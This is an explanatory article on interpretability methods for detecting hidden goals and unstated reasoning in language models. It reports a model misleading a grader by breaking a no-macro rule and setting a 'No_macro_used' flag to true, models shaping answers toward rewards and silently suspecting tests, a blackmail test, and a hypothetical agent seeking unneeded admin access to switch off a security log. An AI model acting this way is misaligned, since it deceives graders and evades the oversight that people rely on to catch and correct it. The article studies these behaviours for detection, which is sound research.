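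Anthropic has also used these descriptions to audit models before release. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training transcript in which the model had to avoid macros, a way of automating steps in a program. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the descriptions, this was a way to mislead a grader, something the model never mentioned in its output.

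A simpler experiment with Opus 4.6 tested whether unstated reasoning about a grader affects behavior. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering the model to match, produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction did. The model's unstated belief about the reward therefore influenced its answer, although choosing one number requires little planning.

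In another case, the descriptions could easily have suggested a plan to deceive. Researchers had Opus 4.6 use a tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model relied on an answer it had computed before calling the tool.

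The same researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those evaluations the model never voiced any suspicion. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the descriptions reflected that topic.

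The method also missed cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions showed. The 50 tokens covered only a small part of each long answer, and even descriptions of tokens next to a passage about being tested didn't mention testing. The results also depend on the layer. In another model, trained to exploit errors in its reward system, descriptions from one layer helped reveal the hidden motive, while those from a later layer mentioned only some of the resulting habits.

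### What would turn a decoded goal into evidence of a plan?

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and a description at step 5 mentions switching off the security log. At step 12 the agent asks for administrator access, which it doesn't need to fix the bug, and at step 20 it switches off the log. The table lists some tests for whether the agent had planned this.

| Test | Result that suggests a plan | What else could explain it |
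|---|---|---|
| Look for the goal at other steps | It appears repeatedly before step 20 | The whole task involves logs |
| Remove the goal at step 5 | The agent leaves the log on | The removal disrupted its work in general |
| Check step 12 after the removal | The agent no longer asks for access | The same feature triggers two separate habits |
| Tell the agent that nobody reads the log | The agent leaves the log on | It has learned to react to that phrase |

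Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' claims about the input text were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens, although they couldn't check this for claims about the model's reasoning. But a representation can persist without being a plan. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began. The cause was probably faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The model seems to have guessed the user's native language, with no further goal.

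A plan can also exist without persisting at every position. An agent might store a goal at one position, as Gemma 3 27B does with its rhyme, or derive the goal again from its instructions each time it is needed. In the second case, removing the goal at one step might have no effect unless researchers also blocked the agent's access to the instructions.

The steps in between are the hardest to test. A change at step 12 shows that the goal affects the agent's route, but it doesn't show that the route helps the agent reach the goal. Researchers could adapt the test that Hanna and Ameisen used for rhymes. They would keep the steps the agent took while it had the goal, remove the goal, and check whether those steps still make the final act more likely.

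The last test in the table follows Smith and colleagues, who recommend changing what a model believes and checking whether its behavior changes to match. Without this test, a strategy is hard to distinguish from a reflex. None of the studies above applied all four tests to a harmful goal.

### Goals that no single word gives away

A hidden goal may affect a whole sequence of actions without determining any single word that an attribution graph could explain. Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing back from a higher-level action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, instead of from a word. Researchers would find a direction in the hidden state that represents the action, using either a probe or the average difference in hidden states between texts with and without the action. They could then trace which earlier features contributed to that direction, as they do for a token.

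In the invented example, researchers could start from the request for administrator access and check whether a feature for switching off the log contributed to it. This might reveal the goal eight steps before the agent acts on it. But Hanna and Ameisen note that few researchers have tried this, and the result would depend on finding a direction that the model uses. The method also needs some action that the goal has already influenced. If there is none, researchers would have to run the agent forward until it can act on the goal.

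### How much hidden planning should we expect?

Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that hidden long-range plans are uncommon in the models they studied. Even Qwen-3 14B rarely planned several tokens ahead, and a plan to deceive someone over many steps would be much harder than planning a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because a model needs both a goal and a way to adapt the preceding text to it. Pretraining also does little to encourage planning, since the training text always supplies the correct intermediate words.

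But planning increased with model size in the same experiments, and frontier models are much larger. Reinforcement learning may increase it further, because a model then has to continue from its own earlier choices, and poor choices lower its reward. Opus 4.6's planned rhyme and Mythos Preview's reasoning about its grader show that frontier models can hold relevant goals and beliefs they don't state.

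There is little public evidence about these larger models. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have rarely traced features in open models with more than 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on much larger open models, but mainly to detect acts already under way. Most of what is known about unstated goals in frontier models comes from case studies that the models' developers chose to publish. These case studies can show that such goals occur, but not how often they occur or how far ahead they reach.
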